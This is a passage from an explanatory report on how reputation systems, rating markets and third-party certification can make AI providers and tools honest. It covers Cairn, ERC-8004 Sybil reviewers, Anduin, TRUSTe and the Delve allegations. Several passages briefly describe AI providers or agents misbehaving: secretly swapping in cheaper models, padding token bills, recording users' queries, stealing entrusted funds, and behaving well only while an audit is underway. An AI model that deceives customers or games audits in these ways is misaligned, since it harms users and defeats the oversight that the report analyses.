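so cheating doesn't pay if the customer is more than 44% likely to notice and leave. But if competition cuts the profit to 0.4 per task, the future business is worth only 3.6, and the provider gains by cheating even if the customer is certain to notice. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers have to pay a premium above cost for quality they can't check in advance. A price war between AI providers can therefore make them less honest.

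Reputation works only if customers notice the cheating and the seller can't easily return under a new name. Customers often can't tell when a credence claim is false, and open markets for agent tools often let sellers start again under a new identity with little difficulty.

### Ratings cover only what raters can see

A traveller who gets an accurate forecast will rate the weather tool highly whether or not it recorded the query. A thousand such ratings are good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but they don't show whether the tool keeps its privacy promise.

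Ratings are more useful for checking claims about rates, such as error rates. A user who checks 100 answers learns little about a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 such users check 100,000 answers between them. If they recognise and report errors, they can test the claim by pooling their reports.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that pools ratings in this way. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rates it afterwards. To reduce the effort of rating, a small language model can read each tool call with an excerpt of the result and write the rating. The model can score seven aspects, including safety. It may detect hidden instructions in a result, but it can't detect what the tool's operator has saved to disk.

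In simulations, Cairn's scores differed from the true accuracy of unreliable agents by an average of 0.017. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tool that works 90% of the time from one that works 70% of the time, but far too coarse to confirm an error rate of 0.001. Ratings lose half their weight every three days so that scores keep up with changes. A tool would therefore need about 700 new ratings a day to maintain the equivalent of 3,000 ratings at full weight. When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function, its records held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources.

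The simulations also included dishonest raters. The scores remained reliable while these raters were in the minority but failed abruptly as their share approached half. When agents refused to use anything with a low score, nobody collected new evidence against the bad agents, and the system stopped detecting nearly all of them.

### When reputation makes an honest expert cheat

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in *Bad Reputation* (2003) that concern for reputation can lead even an honest expert to provide the wrong service. In their example, a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which were necessary. Some mechanics are crooks who always replace the engine, so an honest mechanic who replaces one looks more like a crook.

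Suppose 20% of mechanics are crooks and half of all cars need a new engine. After one engine replacement, the chance that the mechanic is a crook rises from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

A tune-up, by contrast, proves that the mechanic is honest. If customers avoid any mechanic they think is more than 30% likely to be a crook, an honest one may do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine, to keep future customers. But customers realise that even an honest mechanic won't fix a serious fault, so they stay away. In Ely and Välimäki's model, a mechanic who cares enough about the future can lose nearly all business this way. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss is avoidable if the same customer keeps coming back.

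An AI provider could face the same pressure if a website ranked providers by their average bill per task. Providers that pad their bills would rank badly, but so would an honest provider that used its large model on many hard tasks. The honest provider could improve its ranking by sending some of those tasks to its small model instead. Publishing the share of tasks solved next to the average bill would reduce the temptation to do this, where customers can tell whether a task was solved.

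### New names and distrust of newcomers

A tool maker with a bad record can open a new account and publish the same tool under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can do this. People can still cooperate, but newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those who already have good reputations. In a tool market, a new developer might have to work for low prices, or for nothing, until its record is long enough. This discourages cheating, because a cheat who changes names has to go through it again, but every honest newcomer has to go through it too.

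Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one that imposes dues on newcomers, including honest ones. The model has many players who meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because a bad record may then belong to an honest player.

They discuss two ways to make names harder to replace. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, but it also keeps out people who would gain little from taking part, perhaps including the hobbyist who gives away a useful weather tool. The other way is to give each person a free pseudonym that can't be replaced, which requires a system to ensure that nobody gets more than one.

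### Cashing in a good reputation

A good reputation can make cheating more profitable, because customers trust the seller with more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital. A seller's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), which together determine how much business it attracts. In each period the seller can work honestly for a fee or cash in its reputation by taking a large part of what customers have entrusted to it. After cashing in, it can start again under a new identity.

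Let v be the amount customers entrust to the seller per period, f its fee, θ the share it could steal and β the value of next period's income relative to this period's. If reputations change so slowly that v stays constant, honest work is worth

fv / (1 − β).

Cashing in is worth θv, minus the cost of a new identity, plus whatever the new identity earns.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a month, and it charges 6%. With β = 0.9, honest work is worth 60/0.1 = $600. If the agent can steal 70%, it gets $700 at once. A new identity costs $50 and attracts only $10 of business a month, which adds about $5 in future fees. Stealing and starting again under a new identity is therefore worth $655, which is more than the $600 from honest work, so the agent steals.

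An agent with a weaker reputation might stay honest. If customers entrusted it with $400 a month, honest work would be worth $240 and stealing about $235. With these numbers, stealing pays once the monthly amount exceeds about $446, so the agents that look most trustworthy have the most reason to steal. A higher fee, which is Klein and Leffler's premium, can offset this. At 7%, honest work on $1,000 a month is worth $700 and stealing is worth $656.

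A marketplace can also require a stake, money that the seller deposits and forfeits if it cheats. The next table uses the same numbers and assumes that locking up the money costs the seller 3% of the stake each month.

| Stake, as a share of the amount entrusted | Cost of a new identity | Value of honest work | Value of cashing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $600 | $655 |
| 10% | $50 | $570 | $555 |
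| None | Nothing | $600 | $763 |
| 10% | Nothing | $570 | $654 |
| 21% | Nothing | $537 | $534 |

If a new identity costs $50, a 10% stake is enough to make honesty more profitable than stealing. If new identities are free, the agent can steal again under each new name, so the stake has to be about 21%.

Stakes cost honest sellers money. A 10% stake reduces this agent's monthly income from $60 to $57, even if it never cheats. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake never increases the effort an honest seller puts into quality, and can reduce it, because each extra customer becomes less profitable.

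Stakes solve one problem with fines. The marketplace already holds the money, so a seller can't escape by being anonymous or bankrupt. But somebody still has to establish that the seller cheated. Customers notice when their money disappears, though they may not notice a tool secretly recording their queries, so its seller can keep the reputation, the stake and the recorded data.

### Fake reviewers on ERC-8004

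ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared records that anyone can add to for a small fee. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. An identity registry lists the agents, and a reputation registry holds feedback about them. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on these blockchains by mid-May.

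Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and all 155,300 feedback records up to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders.

The registry stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but it checks only the address of the account that submits the rating. An owner can open a second account, send it a little money for fees and use it to praise the agent. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's account. If A funded B and B funded C, they placed B and C in one group. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source.

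| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
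| Median cost of raising an agent's score to 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The abstract gives slightly different shares of agents left without valid feedback: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. By either count, removing the flagged reviewers removes most ratings on two of the three blockchains.

A shared source of money doesn't prove that reviewers are fake, because a cryptocurrency exchange that pays thousands of customers from one account could link strangers in the same way. But the reviewers' behaviour is further evidence that they are fake. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70.

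The method can also miss fakes, because it excludes accounts that got their first money from a program on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found 80 such accounts on Base that traced back to one operator. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

Xiong and colleagues think automated programs wrote much of the flagged feedback, working through long lists of agents. Much of it doesn't look like sellers praising themselves. For agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged records. The flagged records had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion, since the increase was larger (about 16 points) for agents that offered a service.

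The feedback also largely failed to meet the first condition, that raters have observed what they rate. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. Claimed proof meant little because nobody checked it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records with a claimed proof of payment and the same share of those with no evidence.

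### Why a good score costs less than six cents

The registry's built-in summary averages the scores a user selects, and it accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target τ. The required rating is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

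Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but an owner could still submit several perfect scores. Raising an average from m to τ then takes

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten perfect scores to reach 90, at a total cost of under 3 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one.

Manipulating a score costs very little, but most agents also earn very little. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score there. Larger payments would give people more reason to manipulate scores.

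ERC-8004's designers didn't intend the raw average to measure trust. The specification warns that unfiltered feedback is open to Sybil attacks and leaves users or outside services to choose which reviewers to count. The study therefore shows what happens without that filtering. Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, including using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring feedback to refer to a real payment or task.

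### What carries over to curated directories

Curated tool directories should have fewer fake reviews than ERC-8004. A company that runs one can require a verified business account, accept ratings only from customers who have called the tool, and delete suspicious batches of ratings. The flagged shares of 59% to 91% are therefore of little use for estimating fake reviews in such a directory. They are more relevant to any open directory where a new account is free and a reviewer needs no evidence of use.

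Curation also costs money, and a directory with thousands of tools may check little beyond the publisher's name. Even perfect control of identities wouldn't solve the problem of hidden properties, because real customers can't see them.

### Ratings built from payments

A marketplace can base ratings on what customers pay for instead of asking for reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from 66.1 million payments made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service one request at a time. The median payment was one cent, and the payments totalled $6.1 million over 157 days. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments.

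Counting payments alone would be easy to abuse, since a seller can pay itself through fake customers and lose only the transaction fees. Anduin therefore starts from providers the buyer already uses, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money.

Suppose a buyer has spent $4 on a map tool and wants a rating for an unfamiliar weather tool. Customer A has spent $8 on each tool, and customer B has spent $1 on each. In one version of the rating, each customer contributes the smallest of three amounts: what the buyer spent on the map tool, what the customer spent on the map tool, and what the customer spent on the weather tool. A contributes $4 and B contributes $1, so the weather tool scores 5.

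The weather tool's owner can fake this score only by sending fake customers to the map tool and paying its real prices. Ramji and colleagues prove an owner who spends m dollars at honest providers can gain a rating of at most m, no matter how many fake accounts the owner creates. The proof assumes the owner controls none of the buyer's existing providers.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider new to them. The table compares the researchers' preferred version with two simpler rankings.

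| Ranking method | Buyer's next new provider came first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers in common with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. It is also about 23 times the cost of fooling the ranking by shared customers, which predicts purchases equally well. Targeting a single buyer would cost much less. Reaching first place for only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291. That might be worthwhile for a seller hoping to win a few thousand dollars of business.

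A payment doesn't show that the customer was satisfied. About half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, which could mean that the buyer was disappointed, had no further need or switched to a new account. The test also measured whether Anduin could predict purchases, not whether it could identify honest providers. A popular tool that leaks data would score well, as would a provider that earned its rating honestly and was about to exploit it.

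The same data suggest that repeat custom is rare in this market. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 (2.7%) paid again in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have returned with new accounts, but if most buyers do leave, sellers have little future profit to lose by cheating them.

### Paying honest providers with future queries

A large customer can also create its own reputation system by deciding who gets its next query. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, design a procedure for a customer with many queries and several competing model providers. A provider may secretly use a cheaper model or report more tokens than it generated. The customer announces the rules in advance:

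1. Send each provider a trial batch of queries, and calculate the average value of its answers minus the price.
2. Give most of the remaining queries to the best provider, as long as it continues to deliver about as much value as the second-best provider did in the trial. If its average falls too far below that, stop.
3. Send a batch of unchecked queries to each of the other providers, and to the winner if it met the standard.
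4. Send further unchecked queries, with the number for each provider based on its results in the trial.

In the simulation of a million queries, each trial batch had about 4,000. The unchecked queries are the reward for honesty in the trial, because a provider can answer them with its cheapest model and bill for the maximum length. Cao and colleagues set the number of unchecked queries so that a provider earns most by being honest in the trial.

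The customer ends up with roughly the value that the second-best provider would offer. Suppose three providers would honestly deliver value of 10, 8 and 5 cents per query after the price. The first wins the trial, then cuts its quality or pads its bills until the customer gets only 8. Cao and colleagues prove that no procedure of this kind can guarantee much more than the second-best value over many queries. In their simulation, the customer got about 611,000 units of value from the best provider when it followed this strategy, and about 808,000 when it was fully honest. The protection therefore weakens as the gap between the best and second-best providers grows.

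Under this procedure, it doesn't matter whether the provider used the advertised model, as long as the customer gets the promised value. But the customer must be able to score every answer, which was easy in the simulation because the tasks were mathematical problems with known solutions. A layperson couldn't score answers to tax questions, and scores wouldn't show whether a provider had stored the questions.

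The proof also assumes that each provider's more expensive models give better value, that providers know how good their models are, and that the customer follows its own rules. It requires that providers don't collude, but the best two would have a strong incentive to, because the standard for the second stage would fall if both agreed to perform badly in the trial. A hospital could also hardly send thousands of real patient records to providers that it expects to answer with their worst model.

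### Whether exposure costs large developers custom

OpenAI and Google can't easily return under a new name, so reputation should influence them more than it does an anonymous tool maker. They also have more to lose. If a false claim cost a developer 1% of a year's revenue of $10 billion, it would lose $100 million, which is 100 times the largest fine per violation under California's SB 53.

It is much less clear that customers leave when someone exposes a false or misleading claim. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta's announcement stated that an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the ranking. The downloadable version ranked far lower, and developers criticised Meta publicly. But many were also disappointed by the model itself, and because it was free to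 download, there were no direct sales to measure a loss in.

There are also no public figures for how many customers, if any, OpenAI lost over its incorrect HealthBench scores or Workado lost over its 98% accuracy claim.

A developer is most likely to lose customers when a claim is exposed as false if the claim was a reason to buy, a rival's model is about as good, and switching is easy. A programmer who uses a gateway can often change models by editing one line. A company that has spent six months testing its software with one model, or has signed an annual contract, may keep using it even after learning that a figure in the model card was wrong.

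OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after it published the card for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who needs three months to disprove a claim may finish after many customers have already replaced the model. The company keeps its name, but each new model partly resets its reputation, because customers can't be sure that the old model's faults carry over.

Some claims may never reach that point. OpenAI says it monitors all tool use by customers' copies of Astra. If that were untrue, customers would probably learn of it only from an employee or a regulator.

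## Certification: paying a third party to check

In certification, a third party checks a claim and issues a certificate, seal or report, which buyers rely on without seeing the evidence themselves. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could find out whether the company really monitors tool use by customers' copies of Astra, and could tell every customer at once. Certification can also spread the cost of checking. No single customer would buy a $5,000 audit to avoid being overcharged $100 a year, but if an honest provider with 1,000 customers buys it to attract business and passes on the cost, each customer pays $5.

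The certificate is worth that $5 only if the certifier can observe the property being certified. An auditor can search a weather tool's servers for a usage history, but can't easily establish how much computation a past coding task needed. The certifier must also gain more from checking honestly than from selling passing results.

Suppose a certifier has 100 clients a year and charges each $10,000 for an audit that costs $7,000 to do properly. Honest work earns it $300,000 a year. If it values each year's income at 0.9 times that of the year before, its future business is worth 9 × $300,000 = $2.7 million. Skipping the audits and signing every report anyway would save it $700,000 in a year. A certifier that cares only about money will skip them unless it sees at least a 26% chance that buyers will find out and stop accepting its certificates. Buyers may never notice that a certified tool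 keeps their queries, whereas they soon notice when a certified lift gets stuck, so the certifier of an AI tool has nearly as little to fear as the tool's operator.

### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

Even a certifier that never lies may tell buyers very little. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modeled a monopoly certifier that sets its own fee and decides what to publish. He found that it may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

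Suppose the quality of tools is spread evenly from 0 to 10, sellers know the quality of their own tools, and buyers pay what they expect a tool to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging 2.5. Sellers with quality above 5 pay the fee. The others sell uncertified at 2.5, their average quality. The certifier earns 2.5 from half the sellers, or 1.25 per seller in the market.

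The certifier could instead give an identical certificate to everyone who pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified tool is worth 0, every seller will pay almost 5 for the certificate, because certified tools sell for the average value of 5. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. If some tools were harmful, the certifier would have to exclude them, which explains the minimal standard.

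This outcome depends on buyers being suspicious of any seller without a certificate. It also depends on the certifier having a monopoly, since Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition can also push certifiers to be lenient, because sellers choose among them.

### Web seals on the less trustworthy sites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which companies including Microsoft and eBay used. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal told visitors anything. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

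P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

Visitors can't see what a site will do with their email address, but a company called SiteAdvisor tested this with software that entered a new address in each web form and counted the messages sent to it. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

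| Seal | Trustworthy sites among those with the seal | Trustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 of 924 (94.6%) | 97.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 284 of 287 (99.0%) | 97.5% |

By these counts, an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal. Sites with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads.

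TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints, and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

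TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if that is true, a certifier that turns away some applicants can still end up with a worse group than average if untrustworthy sites are keener to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for sending too many emails, while TRUSTe's rules set no limit. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His results show that they were wrong to do so, but don't show that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

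BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better, but only three were untrustworthy, too few to make the difference statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the paper's estimate for BBBOnLine has the opposite sign. The checks also took time, and when BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog.

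Edelman suggests that some visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, or never learn, which lets later members profit from the good reputation of the first ones. In theory, visitors should learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. TRUSTe's history fits Edelman's suggestion, as SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 sites that were members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures use the sites' later behaviour as a proxy for their behaviour when they joined.

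### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

A strict certifier may lose clients to a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an environmental auditor every year since 1996. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

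But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably made up at least part of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

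- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

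Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the plants with the highest readings. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

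Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost auditors 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new system paid them only 21,000 more on average. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on each other, because without repeated readings a plant could add a bribe to the flat fee, and without random assignment an auditor would still win clients by being lenient, even if readings were repeated.

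A regulator could copy this system for AI by assigning auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a common fund and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. That should work for error rates, because the second laboratory can test the same version of the model. It would work less well for data handling, because an operator can delete a database in seconds, before the second laboratory checks it, whereas a factory's emissions are much the same ten days later.

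Plants under both systems also knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. An AI provider that recognises an audit could likewise behave well only during it.

### The Delve allegations

Large companies often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm reviews the evidence for the supplier's security measures. The report can support an AI company's promises about how it protects customers' data. The company under review chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat under the old system.

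Delve, a startup founded by two MIT dropouts in 2023, sold software that was supposed to get companies through such audits in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The company also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and sent the reports to firms that approved them without a real check. Much of the case rests on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared the same typing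 error.

DeepDelver also describes buying the service. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve dropped the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a security test. Before the client had done any work, the client's public "trust page" listed a full set of security measures, more than half of which the client never put in place. If this account is right, the page helped the client win business with claims its customers couldn't check.

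Many of the clients DeepDelver names are AI companies, including Lovable, Bland and Cluely. The list is disputed. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Lovable was among the clients moving to Delve's rivals, while Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it is not a Delve customer.

Delve denies the allegations. The Tech quotes its founders, who called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and said the posts relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The company says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. It also says it has never signed an audit report, since independent auditors review the evidence and make the decision. Templates could explain the shared wording, but not the more serious allegation that conclusions were written before an auditor had seen any evidence.

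Little has been established since. Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and one of the founders confirmed that the two had parted ways. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April, and WeMoral mentions a later class action. Neither the removal nor a lawsuit proves that the reports were false.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may also fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates. Those companies' customers had almost no chance of noticing any problem, because a customer normally sees only one supplier's report, which looks normal by itself. The similarities between reports became visible only when somebody could compare hundreds.

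### Making a false pass expensive

A certifier has more reason to be careful if it has to pay for its mistakes, as accounting firms sometimes do. In March 2026 Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders over its audits of a company with an abandoned nuclear project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026). The case took six years, even though the shareholders, unlike the weather tool's users, could show they had lost money.

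Certifiers can also disclaim responsibility. TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certificates, although the seal was meant to reassure them. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their most negligent decisions, and having them or a regulator publish complaints about certified sites.

Mittal proposes that testers of AI agents publish enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests, so that no one has to take the results on trust. A tester would name a public benchmark, give the random seed used (the number that fixes the random choices in a test) and sign a complete record of the results. The tester would also put down a deposit, which a harmed buyer would receive if a repeat test showed that the results were inflated.

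A public log of all certificates would make hundreds of identical ones easier to spot, though security reports often contain details that companies want to keep private. Mittal also acknowledges that a log won't show whether a tester picked easy tests, and that some abilities are too expensive to test twice. A tester and a seller who collude can still profit until buyers have enough results of their own to compare.

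### When too few buyers understand the certificate

A truthful certificate can also fail if buyers don't know what it means. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which two providers can each offer a standard AI model or a more reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, which reduces that benefit by ℓ. Running it costs the provider an extra c per user, building it costs a fixed amount F, and certifying it costs K.

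Only a share λ of users understand the certificate. The rest see no advantage in the reliable model before they buy, though they would make fewer mistakes with it. On average, users therefore think it is better than the standard model by

Δ = λv − ℓ.

If both providers offer the standard model, each earns t/2 per user in the market, where t measures how strongly users prefer one provider for other reasons, such as a familiar interface. If one provider switches to the reliable model, and both then adjust their prices, it earns

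(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² / (18t) − F − K.

Low quality persists when this is less than t/2. Even if building and certifying the model cost nothing, switching would pay only if

λv > ℓ + c.

Each user's benefit from the reliable model, minus the delay and the running cost, is v − ℓ − c. It doesn't depend on λ, because a user who can't read a certificate still benefits from fewer errors. If λ is small, providers may therefore refuse to build a model that would be worth its cost.

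For example, let v = 6, ℓ = 1, c = 2 and t = 2, with F = 0.5 and K = 0.06. Suppose half of users understand the certificate, and reaching more of them would cost the provider more than it would bring in. A provider with the standard model earns 1 per user in the market. If it switches, it still serves half the market and earns 1 before fixed costs, but 0.44 after them. Both it and its competitor therefore stay with the standard model, even though the switch would have given half of all users a net benefit of 3 each, or 1.5 per user in the market, for a fixed cost of 0.56.

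Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. With these numbers, the market escapes the trap if about three-quarters of users understand the certificate. Clearer and more standardised certificates could help reach that share.

Liability makes errors more expensive for the provider even if no user understands them. In the model, it reduces the extra cost of the reliable version by the damages that version avoids. Here, the provider would switch to the reliable version if the standard version led to about 1.5 more in damages per user. A legal minimum standard would force both providers to switch, for a gain of v − ℓ − c − 2F = 2 per user. Such a standard suits medical advice better than casual drafting, where many people would prefer a faster and cheaper model.

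The model assumes that every certificate is true, so it leaves out the problems with TRUSTe and in Gujarat. Nobody has measured λ for AI certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest evidence, a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In that survey, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. If professional investors find it hard to assess these risks, λ is probably low among ordinary users.

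AI agents might make certificate checks more common. Software can check a certificate's signature and expiry date every time it calls a tool, which no human customer would do. Somebody would still have to tell the agent which certifiers to accept and which claims each certificate covers.

### What AI certificates cover today

Existing schemes range from a check of the publisher's name to repeated tests of the product.

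| Scheme | Who pays | What the checker looks at | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Publishers list tools for free | Whether the publisher controls the account or web domain in the tool's name | The listing stays up, and the registry doesn't read the new code |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company seeking the certificate | How the company manages its AI systems | The certificate normally stays valid, with yearly visits and a full audit every three years |
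| AIUC-1 | The company selling the agent | The company's safeguards and the agent's behaviour in tests | The certificate stands until the next tests, which take place at least quarterly |
| Independent trackers, such as Gray Swan's | The organisation running the tracker | How models behave in its own tests | A new version needs new tests |

A registry's name check stops a stranger from publishing a tool under GitHub's name, but it doesn't show whether the tool's description is true. Other directories may scan the code or review tools by hand, so a listing means little until the buyer knows which checks the directory makes.

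ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate can show that a company has a procedure for recording and correcting errors, but not that its model gives a wrong drug dose less than once in 1,000 answers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues criticise AI governance in general for this emphasis on process. They want certificates to cover how a system affects people once it is in use, including evidence that it does some good. Such certificates would give a hospital more information, but those effects would take longer and cost more to measure.

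AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. The company also offers insurance. Insuring the agents it certifies could give a certifier a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay for the damage if it passes a dangerous one. The incentive is weaker if another company carries most of the risk.

Independent trackers don't need a developer's permission to test its models, so the developer can't choose a more lenient tracker. But they usually test models through the same interface customers use, so they can't see how the developer stores data or what it trained the model on. If the organisation that runs a tracker also sells tests to the developers it ranks, it has a conflict of interest similar to TRUSTe's.

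Connecticut has a pilot programme for independent verifiers, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. Making audits mandatory is not enough, since licensed auditors in Gujarat gave false passes in audits that the law required. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody repeats the tests, the auditors will have much the same incentives as Gujarat's did.

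### Certificates and software updates

Annual audits are also infrequent compared with AI releases. A developer that kept up the pace of OpenAI's two Astra releases would release four or five models between audits. An auditor can instead examine the developer's procedures, which change less often, but will learn less about how the current model behaves.

Mittal suggests having each claim about an agent expire after a set period, such as 30 days, and cancelling the earlier evidence whenever the model behind the agent changes. An operator that doesn't disclose a new model could still keep its old certificate unless hardware attestation or a statistical test reveals the change.

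Frequent checks may also cost more than they save. If the provider in the opening example updated its software every week and paid $5,000 for a new audit each time, the audits would cost $260,000 a year, or $260 per customer, to prevent an overcharge of $100. The provider could reduce the cost by keeping the code that handles billing or customer data separate from the rest. The auditor would then need to return only when that code changed, and a hash could show whether it had.
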